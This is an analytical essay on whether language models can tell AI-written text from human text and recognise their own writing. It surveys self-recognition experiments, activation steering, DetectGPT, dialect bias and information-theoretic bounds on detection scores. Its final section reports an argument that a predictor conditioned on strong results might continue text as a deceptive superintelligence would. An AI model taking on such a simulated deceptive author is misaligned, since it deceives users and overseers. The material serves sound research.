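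Newer models needed the examples less. Without them, GPT-4.1 scored 71% and Claude Opus 4 scored 69%, and by early 2026 the best GPT and Claude models were above 90%. n8programs attributes this mainly to training data. GPT-4 was trained on text that predates most AI writing on the internet, whereas later models were trained on a lot of it. With examples, GPT-4 nearly caught up, which suggests its initial failure wasn't due to a lack of general ability.

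The result shows that GPT-4's first score underestimated what it could extract from the passages. Eight examples are far too few to learn from scratch which of thousands of words and constructions distinguish two kinds of writing, so GPT-4 must already have had some features that separated the passages fairly well, and the examples helped it find them.

But those features might have measured formality, blandness or regular sentence length without amounting to an estimate of whether a human or an AI was writing. If GPT-4's training data contained very little AI text, a human-or-AI variable could hardly have lowered its loss, so GPT-4 probably didn't have one ready to use. It more likely used the examples to combine existing features into a new distinction than to label one it already made.

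There are two more reasons to doubt that only the label was missing. First, the score was 52%, close to the 50% that a model would get by calling everything human. A model that sorted the passages correctly but reversed the labels would have scored far below 50%. Second, if only the label were missing, one example of each kind should be nearly enough, but two examples hardly helped the models Laubrock tested, and sixteen helped only partly.

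The best models had little room to improve on the first test, so n8programs built a harder set of 1,526 passages to measure the effect of examples more clearly. Another model had gotten each of these passages wrong twice. The table gives accuracy without reasoning.

| Model | No examples | Eight of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.8% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9% | 93.8% |

n8programs also ran this set with reasoning switched on, which gives a model more computation before it answers. That added only a few points for GPT-5.5. For Sonnet 4.6 it added 2.2 points without examples and made almost no difference with them. Limited computation was therefore probably not the main obstacle, though a reasoning model can only work with what it manages to put into words.

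### Self-recognition before and after post-training

Self-recognition is a useful test because post-training exposes a model to text much like its own output. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) compared a base model with the chat model made from it. They showed each model one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. An answer counted as correct if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human's text for the same task.

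For comparison, the last column of the table shows how often the chat model's own text had lower perplexity for that model than the human text did. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts the text better.

| Source of the texts | Chat model correct | Base model correct | Own text had lower perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail highlights | 57.2% | 50.0% | 80% |
| BBC summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% | 54% |
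| Tasks based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% | 64% |
| Continuations of varied texts | 65.8% | 48.5% | 99% |

The base model was at chance throughout, and the chat model beat chance on every source except the Wikipedia tasks. But on three of the four sources, choosing the text with lower perplexity would have been more accurate than the chat model's answers. When the chat model had to choose between two texts, its answers were almost uncorrelated with the texts' perplexities. The model's probabilities contained a strong clue to authorship that was mostly not reflected in its answers.

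The base model also used a difference between its own texts and human ones but attached the wrong label to it. On two of the sources, its texts tended to be longer. When asked which of two texts it had written, it treated greater length as a sign of someone else's writing, so it did worse than when the researchers trimmed the texts to equal length. The chat model also used length, but correctly treated it as a sign of its own writing.

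Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the chat model's internal state that was more active for its own texts. Adding this direction made the model claim to have written a text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written it. Removing the direction reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written the text.

The same direction was also more active for self-written texts in the base model, but its activity was related to the answers only in the chat model. This fits the idea that post-training connected existing information to the question. But the correlations were only a little above 0.1. The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, so it may represent typical assistant writing rather than the model as an author.

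G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for self-recognition in models' predictions. They measured the entropy of each next-token distribution, which is the model's expected loss if its probabilities are correct. They gave five post-trained models the answers that all five had written to the same 20 questions, and each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The advantage was roughly 0.14 to 0.58 bits per token in models of about 70 billion parameters and essentially absent in models of about two billion.

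The effect was also essentially absent in the base version of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with published training stages. It appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. Later training extended it to text outside that part. Post-training may therefore make a model more sensitive to its own writing, as well as teaching it what to call that writing.

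A model can have low entropy on its own text without representing itself as the author. G. and Lindsey traced part of this low entropy to a representation of how surprising the latest token was, and few tokens in a model's own text are surprising to it. They then tested whether the model uses this representation when it has to report that a response isn't entirely its own.

Researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to choose a food and explain why it was interesting, then to say whether someone else had supplied the start of its answer. After the model had written the whole answer itself, they replaced its stored states for the request with states from a request about haggis. The model then tended to report that someone had supplied the opening, because its choice of food no longer matched the altered request. The replacement had this effect in each of the eight subject areas for at least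 one timing.

G. and Lindsey then separated the change into a part that lay along the directions for entropy and surprise and a part that didn't. The first part had no effect on the report and the second had the full effect, so the report didn't depend on the surprise signal that influenced the predictions. This is direct evidence that a signal can affect prediction without contributing to a related explicit judgement. But the model could make this judgement, which was about whether an answer matched a request, so the experiment doesn't show a failure to name an author.

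Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, found this kind of failure in three models of about eight billion parameters. The models recognised their own writing with an average accuracy of between 39% and 49% when asked about one text at a time. The researchers then used labelled texts to build a classifier on the models' final internal states, and altered those states so that the models would give the classifier's answer. Accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%.

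Most of that gain comes from the classifier. The procedure identifies who wrote the text and then changes the model's answer to match. This shows that the texts can be told apart by the models' final states, but not that the models used the difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the information is lost when the network converts its state into word probabilities. That is possible, but the results would be the same if the network had not learned to connect the difference to "Yes" and "No".

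Post-training also doesn't generally produce self-recognition. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested models on texts written by ten models. When asked whether they had written a text, most scored below 90%, which is presumably what a model would get by always saying no. When asked which of the ten had written it, they were right about 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Telling assistant writing from human writing is evidently much easier than telling one assistant from another, and Ackerman and Panickssery's chat model could barely tell assistants apart once the texts were equally long.

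### Twenty-two personas

In self-recognition tests, the true author is either the model or somebody else. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, added more possible authors by having Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write as 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. Each persona wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles. The model then labeled the summaries as its own or someone else's, both as its default Assistant and as each persona.

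As the Assistant, the model answered "Me" with an average probability of 89% for the librarian's summaries and 5% for the pirate's. G. compared these probabilities, or claim rates, with the entropy gap and the internal distance. The entropy gap is the model's average entropy on a persona's text when it reads as the Assistant, minus its average entropy when it reads as that persona. The internal distance is the distance between the model's average states when its instructions make it the persona and when they leave it as the Assistant.

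Across the 22 personas, the Assistant's claims correlated strongly with both the entropy gap (−0.81) and the internal distance (−0.88), where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The Assistant rarely claimed text that was much easier to predict for the persona that wrote it. In this case, its explicit answers did follow something closely related to prediction.

The relationship did not hold for the more unusual personas. The pirate claimed the dragon's text with probability 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with probability only 0.30. For readers like these, how much easier the text was for its actual writer to predict no longer helped explain their claims. How much easier the text was for them to predict than for the Assistant explained their claims better. G. tried the other personas in place of the Assistant, and none worked as consistently.

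G. suggests that the model may be comparing only two hypotheses, that the current persona wrote the text or that the Assistant did. If so, the model would be inferring the author, but from too few candidates. When a model playing a dragon is asked about a pirate's text, it would be judging something closer to whether the text is unlike the Assistant's. This would be another way for a model to have useful information about style and still name the wrong author.

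However, these are correlations across 22 personas in one model. A pirate's vocabulary could lower the claim rate, widen the entropy gap and increase the internal distance without any of these three effects causing another. Entropy also can't be the whole explanation, because the Assistant had very low entropy on memorised text such as the Declaration of Independence but almost never claimed to have written it.

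G. also intervened on the model's internal state by pushing the early layers along a direction associated with entropy. This raised the average probability of claiming authorship from about 0.05 to 0.99, but it did so for both the model's own summaries and human ones. The model became more likely to claim a text without getting better at telling the two kinds apart. The effect also came mainly from changes to the positions before the summary. When G. changed the summary's own positions, the model claimed its own texts less often, whichever way G. pushed. The causal evidence is therefore weaker than the correlations might suggest.

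### A detector made from probabilities

A person can build a detector from a predictor's probabilities without prompting it for an answer. In the two-author corpus, someone who knows the habits of A and B can compare the probability of a text under each author, which gives the odds of 81 to 1 for "1, 1, 0, 1". The same method works for human and AI text with a good predictor for each. Usually a person has only one language model and has to find a feature of its probabilities that distinguishes the two kinds of text.

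Models tend to generate high-probability text, so early detectors checked only whether the model gave a passage a high probability. But a simple or famous human passage can also be highly probable. Stanford HAI's *Human Writer or AI?* (2023) describes DetectGPT, a detector by Eric Mitchell and colleagues that compares each passage with about 100 slightly altered versions. A model tends to give its own wording a higher probability than nearby alternatives. Human wording has less of an advantage because the writer didn't choose it using the model's probabilities.

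Suppose a model gives an AI passage a log loss of 200 bits and its altered versions an average of 215, while it gives a human passage 260 bits and its altered versions an average of 262. The alterations add 15 bits to the AI passage's loss and only 2 to the human passage's, so a threshold between 2 and 15 bits separates them. In Mitchell and colleagues' first experiments, DetectGPT was correct up to 95% of the time across five open models. It was somewhat less reliable when one model scored a passage that another had written.

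A model can do no better than chance when asked whether an AI wrote a passage and still supply probabilities that make a good detector. But the detector's accuracy is weak evidence that the model infers authors. DetectGPT would work in principle with a model whose training data contained no AI text, because it exploits how the passage was generated. It also runs the model about a hundred times, then averages and compares the results, and the model may never make that comparison itself.

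### Judgements that change with dialect

Models can also respond to a writer's dialect in ways that differ from their explicit statements. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on tweets in African American English or standardised American English. In one set, the two tweets in each pair had the same meaning. The prompts asked what each tweet's writer was like, without mentioning race, and the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to different adjectives.

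GPT-4 most strongly favoured the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant" for writers of African American English. When the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, its top five adjectives were all positive and included "intelligent" and "brilliant". Dialect alone shifted the predictions in a negative direction that did not show in the direct answers.

An earlier version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes imaginary trials in which the defendant's words were the only evidence. The models convicted the defendant in 68.7% of cases when the words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in the standard dialect. The paper also compares GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had further training on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability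 of the direct descriptions rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while that of the descriptions prompted by dialect rose only from −1.15 to −1.03.

These results show that training can change a model's explicit statements about a group without changing how it responds to that group's writing. Hofmann and colleagues didn't ask the models to identify the dialect, so the results don't show that the models failed to do so. The two prompts differ in subject as well as directness, since one is about the writer of a particular tweet and the other is about a whole ethnic group.

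Later studies limit the finding further. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had three newer models rate tweets for 12 traits and again found bias when the prompt didn't name the dialect. Naming it made the bias larger. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias when the prompt named a dialect than when it only used one. Models may have learned to avoid negative statements about African Americans but not about dialects, so the gap between explicit and implicit judgements depends on which label a prompt uses.

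### Evidence that the information is there

"Present but unusable" can become an excuse for any failure. If a model can't identify who wrote a text, one can always claim that it has the information but can't express it. The concept of usable information doesn't solve this problem by itself, because a powerful enough set of readouts could recover anything a detector could find from the text alone. The claim must be that this model uses the information, which requires evidence other than the failed answers.

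The most direct evidence would come from the model's predictions. Suppose that one author writes "whilst" in 80% of the places where either "whilst" or "while" would fit, and another in 10%. An experimenter could write two openings with the same content, one in each author's style and neither containing either word, and then measure the probability the model gives "whilst" at a later point where both words fit. Probabilities of 0.78 after the first author's opening and 0.12 after the second's would correspond to posterior probabilities of about 97% and 3% that the first author is writing. If the model then named the author correctly only half the time, we could fairly say that it used the information but couldn't report it. If the probability of "whilst" were the same after both openings, that explanation would fail for this word choice.

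The explanation for the bad answer needs its own test. If the model lacks the right label, a few labelled examples should correct its answers, reversed labels should reverse them, and random labels shouldn't help. If the question doesn't make the model use the relevant internal state, copying that state to where the model forms its answer should help without any labelled examples. If the model needs more computation to answer, extra reasoning steps should help more than extra examples.

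Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction that was more active for the base model's own texts but unrelated to its answers. This nearly supports the claim, but a successful probe alone doesn't show that the model uses the direction to predict text. The remaining step is to alter the direction while the base model continues ordinary text and see whether its next-token predictions change as they would for a different author.

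## What a weak detection score can and cannot rule out

A detection score measures only how often one readout correctly labels text as AI or human, so a language model with a low score may still model whether the author is an AI. Two bounds from information theory show how much we can infer from such a score about what the text reveals.

### Any detector sets a floor

Suppose that humans wrote half of a collection of texts and AI systems wrote the other half, so that the author of each text is one bit of information. A detector reads a text and answers "human" or "AI", and it is wrong with probability e. The mutual information between text and author is then at least:

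I(text; author) ≥ 1 − h(e)

Here h is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability e:

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

It is 1 when e is 1/2, and 0 when e is 0 or 1.

This is a case of Fano's inequality. Anyone who knows the detector's answer and whether it was right also knows who the author is. So someone who knows only the answer can't be more uncertain about the author than about whether the answer was right, and that uncertainty is at most h(e). The answer therefore carries at least 1 − h(e) bits about the author. The detector computed its answer from the text, so the text must carry at least as much.

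If the detector is a language model, its answer depends on the text only through its internal states, so together those states must also carry at least 1 − h(e) bits.

A detector that is wrong 91% of the time gives the same floor as one that is right 91% of the time, since reversing its answers makes it right 91% of the time. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) reports a similar case. The detectors treated higher perplexity as a sign of AI text, but modern AI text turned out to have systematically lower perplexity than human text. After the direction was corrected, the AUROC was about 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, and guessing gives 0.5. The uncorrected AUROC must have been about 0.09, which looks like total failure even though the scores contained just as much information.

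### Only the best possible detector sets a ceiling

An upper limit on the information requires the optimal detector, the one with the lowest possible error given everything in the text. If its error is e*, then:

I(text; author) ≤ 1 − 2e*

If two authors are equally likely to have written a text, and the optimal detector has an average error rate of e*, the text provides at most 1 − 2e* bits of information about which author wrote it. This bound follows from a proof in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970). Suppose that after reading a particular text, the detector assigns the two authors probabilities p and 1 − p. It names the likelier author, so its chance of error is the smaller of the two probabilities. The remaining uncertainty, h(p), is at least twice that chance of error. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the uncertainty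 is 0.47 bits and twice the error is 0.2. Averaged over all texts, the remaining uncertainty is therefore at least 2e* of the original one bit.

| Accuracy | Floor, for any detector | Ceiling, only if no better detector exists |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 55% | 0.007 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 94% | 0.67 bits | 0.88 bits |

A weak detection score can result from a poor detector, even when the texts contain ample information about their authors. In the corpus of two authors who write only 1s and 0s, 100 tokens are enough to identify the author almost with certainty, but a detector that tosses a coin is right only half the time on a balanced collection. Treating the coin's score as a ceiling would lead to the false conclusion that these texts contain no information about their authors. The mistake is just as serious, though harder to notice, when the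 detector is a large language model with a badly chosen prompt.

*A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information* (2018) describes the same situation in data analysis, where the information in a decoder's answers is used as a lower bound on the information in the signals it decodes. The paper derives an upper bound too, and notes that even the lowest possible error doesn't determine the information exactly. With an optimal accuracy of 55%, the information is at its lower bound of 0.007 bits if the likelier author of each text has a 55% probability. It is at its upper bound of 0.10 bits if a tenth of the texts identify their authors with certainty and the rest reveal nothing about theirs.

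A weak score from one readout therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can detect, but no upper bound. GPT-4's score rose from 52% to 85% when its prompt included eight labelled passages, which shows how much a single readout can miss.

### If the best possible score were weak

If someone proved that 55% was the best possible accuracy on some collection of documents, the ceiling of 0.10 bits would apply to every model that read them. Telling an ideal predictor whether a human or an AI wrote a document would also save at most 0.10 bits on average. If the information about the author were spread evenly over the documents, human and AI writers would produce nearly the same texts, and training would barely reward a network for distinguishing the two.

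Even a weak optimal score wouldn't show that a model has no author variable. A model could have one that correctly stayed near 50-50 on most texts in the collection and became confident on others. The score limits how confident any model can justifiably be, but only about the texts in that collection.

Detection accuracy depends heavily on the length of the document. Suppose each paragraph contains one independent clue that points to the right author 55% of the time. An optimal detector that takes a majority vote of the clues is right 55% of the time with one paragraph, about 84% with 100, and more than 99.9% with 1,000. Hellman and Raviv show that the optimal detector's error falls at least exponentially as independent observations of this kind accumulate. Clues in real writing aren't independent, since a writer who is formal in one paragraph will probably be formal in the next, so accuracy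 should rise more slowly.

Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 13.8% of 29 stories under 500 words and 43.3% of 30 stories over 4,000 words. A weak score on short excerpts is therefore poor evidence about a predictor that has already read several thousand words by the same author.

The ceiling also depends on what counts as AI text. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that researchers have no consistent definition of it. The term can cover translations, paraphrases and human drafts that a model has polished, but detectors are mostly trained and tested on models' responses to simple, direct prompts. They cite a test in which the detector Binoculars had an AUROC of 55% on text by Claude and at least 88% on text by several other models. How much information AI text carries about its author therefore depends on the mixture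 of systems, prompts and editing.

In practice, nobody can prove that a detector is optimal. The best available evidence would be many good detectors of different kinds levelling off at about the same score, but scores for prompted language models have kept improving.

### From 55% to 94% on the same documents

Researchers used to dismiss prompting a language model as a way to detect AI text. Desai and colleagues recount that earlier studies found prompted models biased towards one label and less accurate than trained detectors. Baidya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using two collections of question-and-answer pairs. One paired human answers with ChatGPT's, and the other paired them with answers from Mistral-7B, a small model. The researchers matched the answers for length. The best open model they prompted, a version of Llama 2, reached an AUROC of 0.898, and GPT-4o-mini reached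 0.909. Networks fine-tuned for the task reached at least 0.994 on the kind of text they were trained on, but no detector did well across every source and subject.

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, so those results are weak evidence about current models. Desai and colleagues used the same prompt to ask 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, who wrote a document's prose and who came up with its ideas. For each question, the model estimated the share that came from an AI, from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as "AI". They drew 860 documents from 24 public datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing.

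Accuracy on prose was 55% for GPT-4o (released in 2024), 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025), and 94% for Fable 5.2 (November 2026). These figures give equal weight to four kinds of document, two with human prose and two with AI prose, so they correspond to a collection in which human and AI prose are equally common, as the bounds require.

These results show that a weak score from one detector does not mean the documents contain little information about who wrote them. Anyone who had treated GPT-4o as the optimal detector would have concluded that these documents contained at most 0.10 bits about who wrote the prose, but Fable 5.2's score on the same documents shows that they contained at least 0.67. That minimum rises to about 0.74 bits after accounting for the kinds of error Fable 5.2 made, because it never called human prose AI in this sample. The estimate for GPT-4o could be off by up to about four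 points either way, so its answers were barely distinguishable from guesses.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the prose for each kind of document. Pangram 4.1 is a commercial detector trained for the task.

| Model | Human ideas, human prose | AI ideas, human prose | AI ideas, AI prose | Human ideas, AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 81.2 |
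| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 79.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 98.7 | 76.0 | 95.1 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6 | 56.0 | 89.5 | 53.4 |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 96.5 | not scored |

The best models make most of their errors in the last column, and many of those errors may result from how the study defines AI prose. It counts a human text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all, and one dataset includes edits that change a median of only 2% of the words. Even an optimal detector might miss many of these. The researchers didn't score Pangram on this kind of document because it calls a text AI-assisted only after heavier editing.

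The best closed models rarely mistook human writing for AI writing. Of 9,687 English documents written by humans, Gemini 4 Carbon mislabelled one as AI, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each mislabelled 0.1%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, mislabelled 2.15%. Of 812 news articles that appeared after all the models were released and that Pangram labelled human, Carbon labelled 0.5% as AI, Fable 5.2 labelled 1.8%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled 20.6%. Some of these may not be errors, because nobody has verified who wrote the articles.

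Old benchmark texts might have appeared in the models' training data, but that doesn't seem to explain the high scores. On 200 stories that people published or models generated after the training cutoffs of Opus 5.5 and Sol, each model scored within 3.4 points of its accuracy on the older fiction. In a July 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, trained detectors rarely flagged passages that well-known authors had published before 2022, but they still sometimes missed AI imitations of those authors.

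The premise that language models detect AI text poorly no longer holds for the best closed models. It is still partly true of open-weight models, the best of which, Kimi K3.1 Pro, averaged 83% on prose. These scores don't show how a base model would do, because the prompt asks for a structured report, which suits models trained to follow instructions.

### Fifty-five per cent of what?

The same percentage can mean something very different when there are more than two possible authors. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55.5% of the 15,136 ICML 2020 peer reviews, which were written by 3,342 people. That is almost the same as GPT-4o's accuracy at telling human prose from AI prose. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. One researcher, who had co-chaired the conference's programme, ran this part of the study alone so that the others never saw the reviews.

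Fano's inequality has a version for any number of authors. If M authors are equally likely, the floor is:

log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1)

If the 3,342 reviewers had all written the same number of reviews, Fable 5.2's score would imply that a review carries at least 5.5 bits of information about who wrote it, several hundred times the 0.007-bit minimum implied by GPT-4o's 55%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named only 5.4% of the reviewers, but the minimum would still be about 0.33 bits. A detector choosing between two equally likely authors would need to be right more than 82% of the time to imply the same minimum. Feder and Merhav (1994) describe Fano's inequality as a tight lower bound on error for a given amount of uncertainty, and also derive a tight upper bound on the lowest achievable error.

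The information that identifies an author needn't be about writing style. On public journal reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. To see how much the topic alone reveals, Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to name researchers who work on the subject of each of 34 recent papers. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases from five keywords and in 53% from the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named an author in 76%. A predictor could use most of what a title reveals to predict technical vocabulary, without connecting it to a person.

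A model with low average accuracy can also be much more reliable on some texts than on others. On the study's recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time overall, but 87% of the time on the quarter of texts for which it reported at least 25% confidence.

### One model, several scores

GPT-6.1 Sol is a good test case for inferring what a model has learned from a weak score, because it scored 93% at telling human prose from AI prose but 23% at naming the lab. Someone who saw only the second score might conclude that Sol had learned very little about AI authorship. The texts did contain information about which lab they came from, since Fable 5.2 named the right one for 60% of them.

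Sol answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly every text, so it correctly identified the source of 83% of OpenAI's texts, 68% of Anthropic's and almost none of those from eight smaller labs. A model's failure to tell AI systems apart is therefore weak evidence about whether it distinguishes AI systems from people.

Some wrong attributions may barely reduce a predictor's accuracy. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues point out that this fits reports that Moonshot trained on Claude's output, and all three detectors identified the same dry wit in both models' writing. If Kimi K3 does write much like Claude, a predictor that misattributes its text to Claude will still predict most of it well.

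The amount of reasoning a model does can affect its score as much as the question it is asked. On comments by Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, it named the right username 8% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 38% at its highest. The figures were 88% and 89% for very familiar users, and 0% and 8% for unfamiliar ones. The weights were the same throughout, so the 8% score for slightly familiar users depended on how much Fable 5.2 reasoned as well as on what it had learned about them.

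That result rests on only 19 slightly familiar accounts. The researchers also ran the comparison through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Fable 5.2 declined to answer much more often there, so the comments it answered differed somewhat between settings. Among comments with valid answers at both settings, accuracy rose from 8% to 44%.

The low-effort score may still be the better guide to a model's ordinary predictions, because a model doesn't normally write out pages of reasoning about the author before it predicts the next token of a text. If it can name a user only after long reasoning, the name probably has little influence on those predictions. This defense of the inference is plausible for names, but much less so for the features that the reasoning starts from. A model must already represent something distinctive about a comment before it can reason from that to a username.

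A detection score also depends on the prompt. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the public list of 3,672 ICML reviewers, it named the right reviewer for 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews, compared with 55% of the same reviews without the list. Part of that gain came from the information in the list, which rules out everyone who didn't review for the conference. Rewording a prompt adds no such information, but it can still raise accuracy, though not always by much. Sol's accuracy on who came up with a text's ideas was 85% with a bare question and 97% with a prompt that defined the terms and asked for evidence, mainly because it made far fewer false accusations. Its accuracy on prose rose only from 88% to 90%.

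Finally, the threshold for answering "AI" can hide a model's ability to tell AI text from human text. Suppose a model estimates the AI share of every human text at 0.1 and of every AI text at 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels everything human and is right half the time, but with a threshold of 0.2 it is always right. Some older models may have had a similar problem. Llama 3.1 70B was right about the prose of 30.5% of the 860 documents, close to the 32.4% it would have scored by labeling every document human. This suggests it labeled nearly everything human, but its estimates may still have been higher for AI prose.

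### What strong detection leaves open

If Fable 5.2 can recognise AI prose 94% of the time, its states must carry information about whether the author is an AI by the time it answers. But a high score doesn't show that a human-or-AI label drives its next-token predictions.

The study's prompt asked the model to list observations, with quotations, before giving its verdict. The model may therefore have worked out the author information behind the verdict while writing the list. It may not have had that information in the same form while reading the text, and it might not compute it if its only task were to continue the text.

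Some excellent detectors don't predict the next token. The networks that Baidya and colleagues tested were first trained on tasks such as filling in hidden words, then fine-tuned to label text as human or AI. On familiar text, a classifier called XGBoost did equally well using about 60 measurements of style, such as the density of phrases typical of AI. It relied partly on perplexity scores from a language model, but it makes no next-token predictions that an author label could influence.

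A predictor can use the cues that identify an AI without labeling the author. Desai and colleagues found that the detectors associate Claude with spaces around dashes, and GPT with curly quotation marks and no comma before the "and" in a list. A detector can count a spaced dash as evidence for Claude, but a predictor can just copy the spacing at the next dash. Showing that a predictor does more than copy would require evidence that changing one habit affects its predictions about another. For example, curly quotation marks in an opening would have to lower the predicted probability of a comma before the "and" in a later list.

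A verdict may also draw on knowledge that has little to do with how a text continues. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it was written before language models were in use. When it used this argument on texts with human ideas in AI prose, it judged the prose correctly only 35% of the time, compared with 80% for such texts in general. Dates rarely decided the outcome, though. When the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, at most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on prose changed. Still, the explanations show that a model can support a verdict with historical facts as well as the sound of the prose.

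There is a reasonable case that newer predictors use the label. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI systems generated 31% of the tokens in good-quality web text from August 2026. If the same share of documents came from AI, knowing whether the author was human could save an ideal predictor up to 0.89 bits per document, compared with 0.08 bits if AI wrote only one document in a hundred. The evidence in the text could save far more. Training on such a corpus should therefore make a network more likely to distinguish the two kinds of writer. But the corpus presumably also contains much commentary on what AI writing sounds like, which could make a model better at judging who wrote a text without changing how it continues an essay.

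An imitation test comes closer to linking recognition with prediction. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums they posted in, and asked it to write two comments in each user's style. They then gave each comment back to Opus 5.5 and asked who had written it. It named the target from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 familiar accounts that it could also identify from real comments, 4% of the 219 familiar accounts that it couldn't identify from real comments, and none of the 149 unfamiliar accounts that it couldn't identify.

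Recognition and imitation evidently draw on some of the same knowledge, and imitation involves choosing tokens. The name influenced what Opus 5.5 wrote, but the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so Opus 5.5 never had to infer it from a text before using it. Opus 5.5 also judged the imitations, and it might have recognised its own idea of a user in text that the user's regular readers would not recognise as that user's.

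## Whether detection scores on ordinary text apply to a conditioned predictor

Benchmarks for detecting AI text mostly contain essays, news stories and reviews like those people and models write every day. A conditioned predictor may receive much more unusual text, such as the opening of a paper that solves a famous open problem. Desai and colleagues found that the best models now classify the prose of benchmark documents correctly about 94% of the time, but a high or low score is weak evidence of how a predictor would continue such a paper.

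### From a strong result to an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a prompt containing an unusually strong result shifts a predictor towards whatever could have produced it. In their chess example, an exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely the work of exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly the work of a computer. A good predictor's guess about the player should have changed even if the moves were identical, because the set of players who could have made them had changed.

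The same reasoning applies to research papers. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million papers, AI wrote 1% of them, and one human paper in a million and one AI paper in a hundred reach a certain quality. Then 99 human papers and 10,000 AI papers reach it, so AI wrote about 99% of them. A predictor that recognises the quality should assign a probability of about 99% to an AI author, even if the paper's style is equally common among humans and AI systems. If humans used that style ten times as often as AI systems did, the probability would still be about 91%.

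The conclusion depends on all three of the numbers behind it:

| Share of papers by AI | Human papers this good | AI papers this good | Chance that AI wrote one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

The last row resembles chess back when computers played no better than people. Strong work is evidence of an AI author only where AI systems produce it more often than humans do.

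The predictor must also be able to recognise the quality, and a prompt often contains only a claim to it. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model's continuation began by saying that no single solution existed. When they added the name of a research group and the words "Technical Report" to the title, the continuation claimed to present a solution. Suppose that one human paper in 10,000 falsely claims a result of the quality in the example, and that AI systems never make false claims. The 10,099 genuine papers are then joined by 9,900 false ones, so a paper that makes the claim is only about 50% likely to have an AI author. A complete proof that the predictor could check would bring the probability back to 99%.

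Hubinger and colleagues think a predictor could continue a text as a malign superintelligence would, even if its training corpus contained no writing by one, because it should give some probability to one existing. Suppose it gives a probability of one in 10,000 that a deceptive superintelligence already exists and can fake any evidence. If a prompt describes events that would otherwise have a probability of one in a million, the probability that the superintelligence caused them rises to 99%. The researchers therefore advise against asking a model for more than it can produce, since a more ambitious request makes an AI author more likely without improving the answer.

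This version is much more speculative because it needs a predictor that models the world behind its training text, and it relies on a probability that the predictor can't learn directly from any training document. Hubinger and colleagues also mention a less alarming possibility, that the predictor might infer a world where human research is simply further along.

### The article by "an AI writer"

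Hubinger and colleagues gave another version of GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI" and had it choose the most likely token at each step. It wrote a bland article about lost jobs and possible misuse, which ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." They suggest that, at least by the end, the model gave most of its probability to an AI author.

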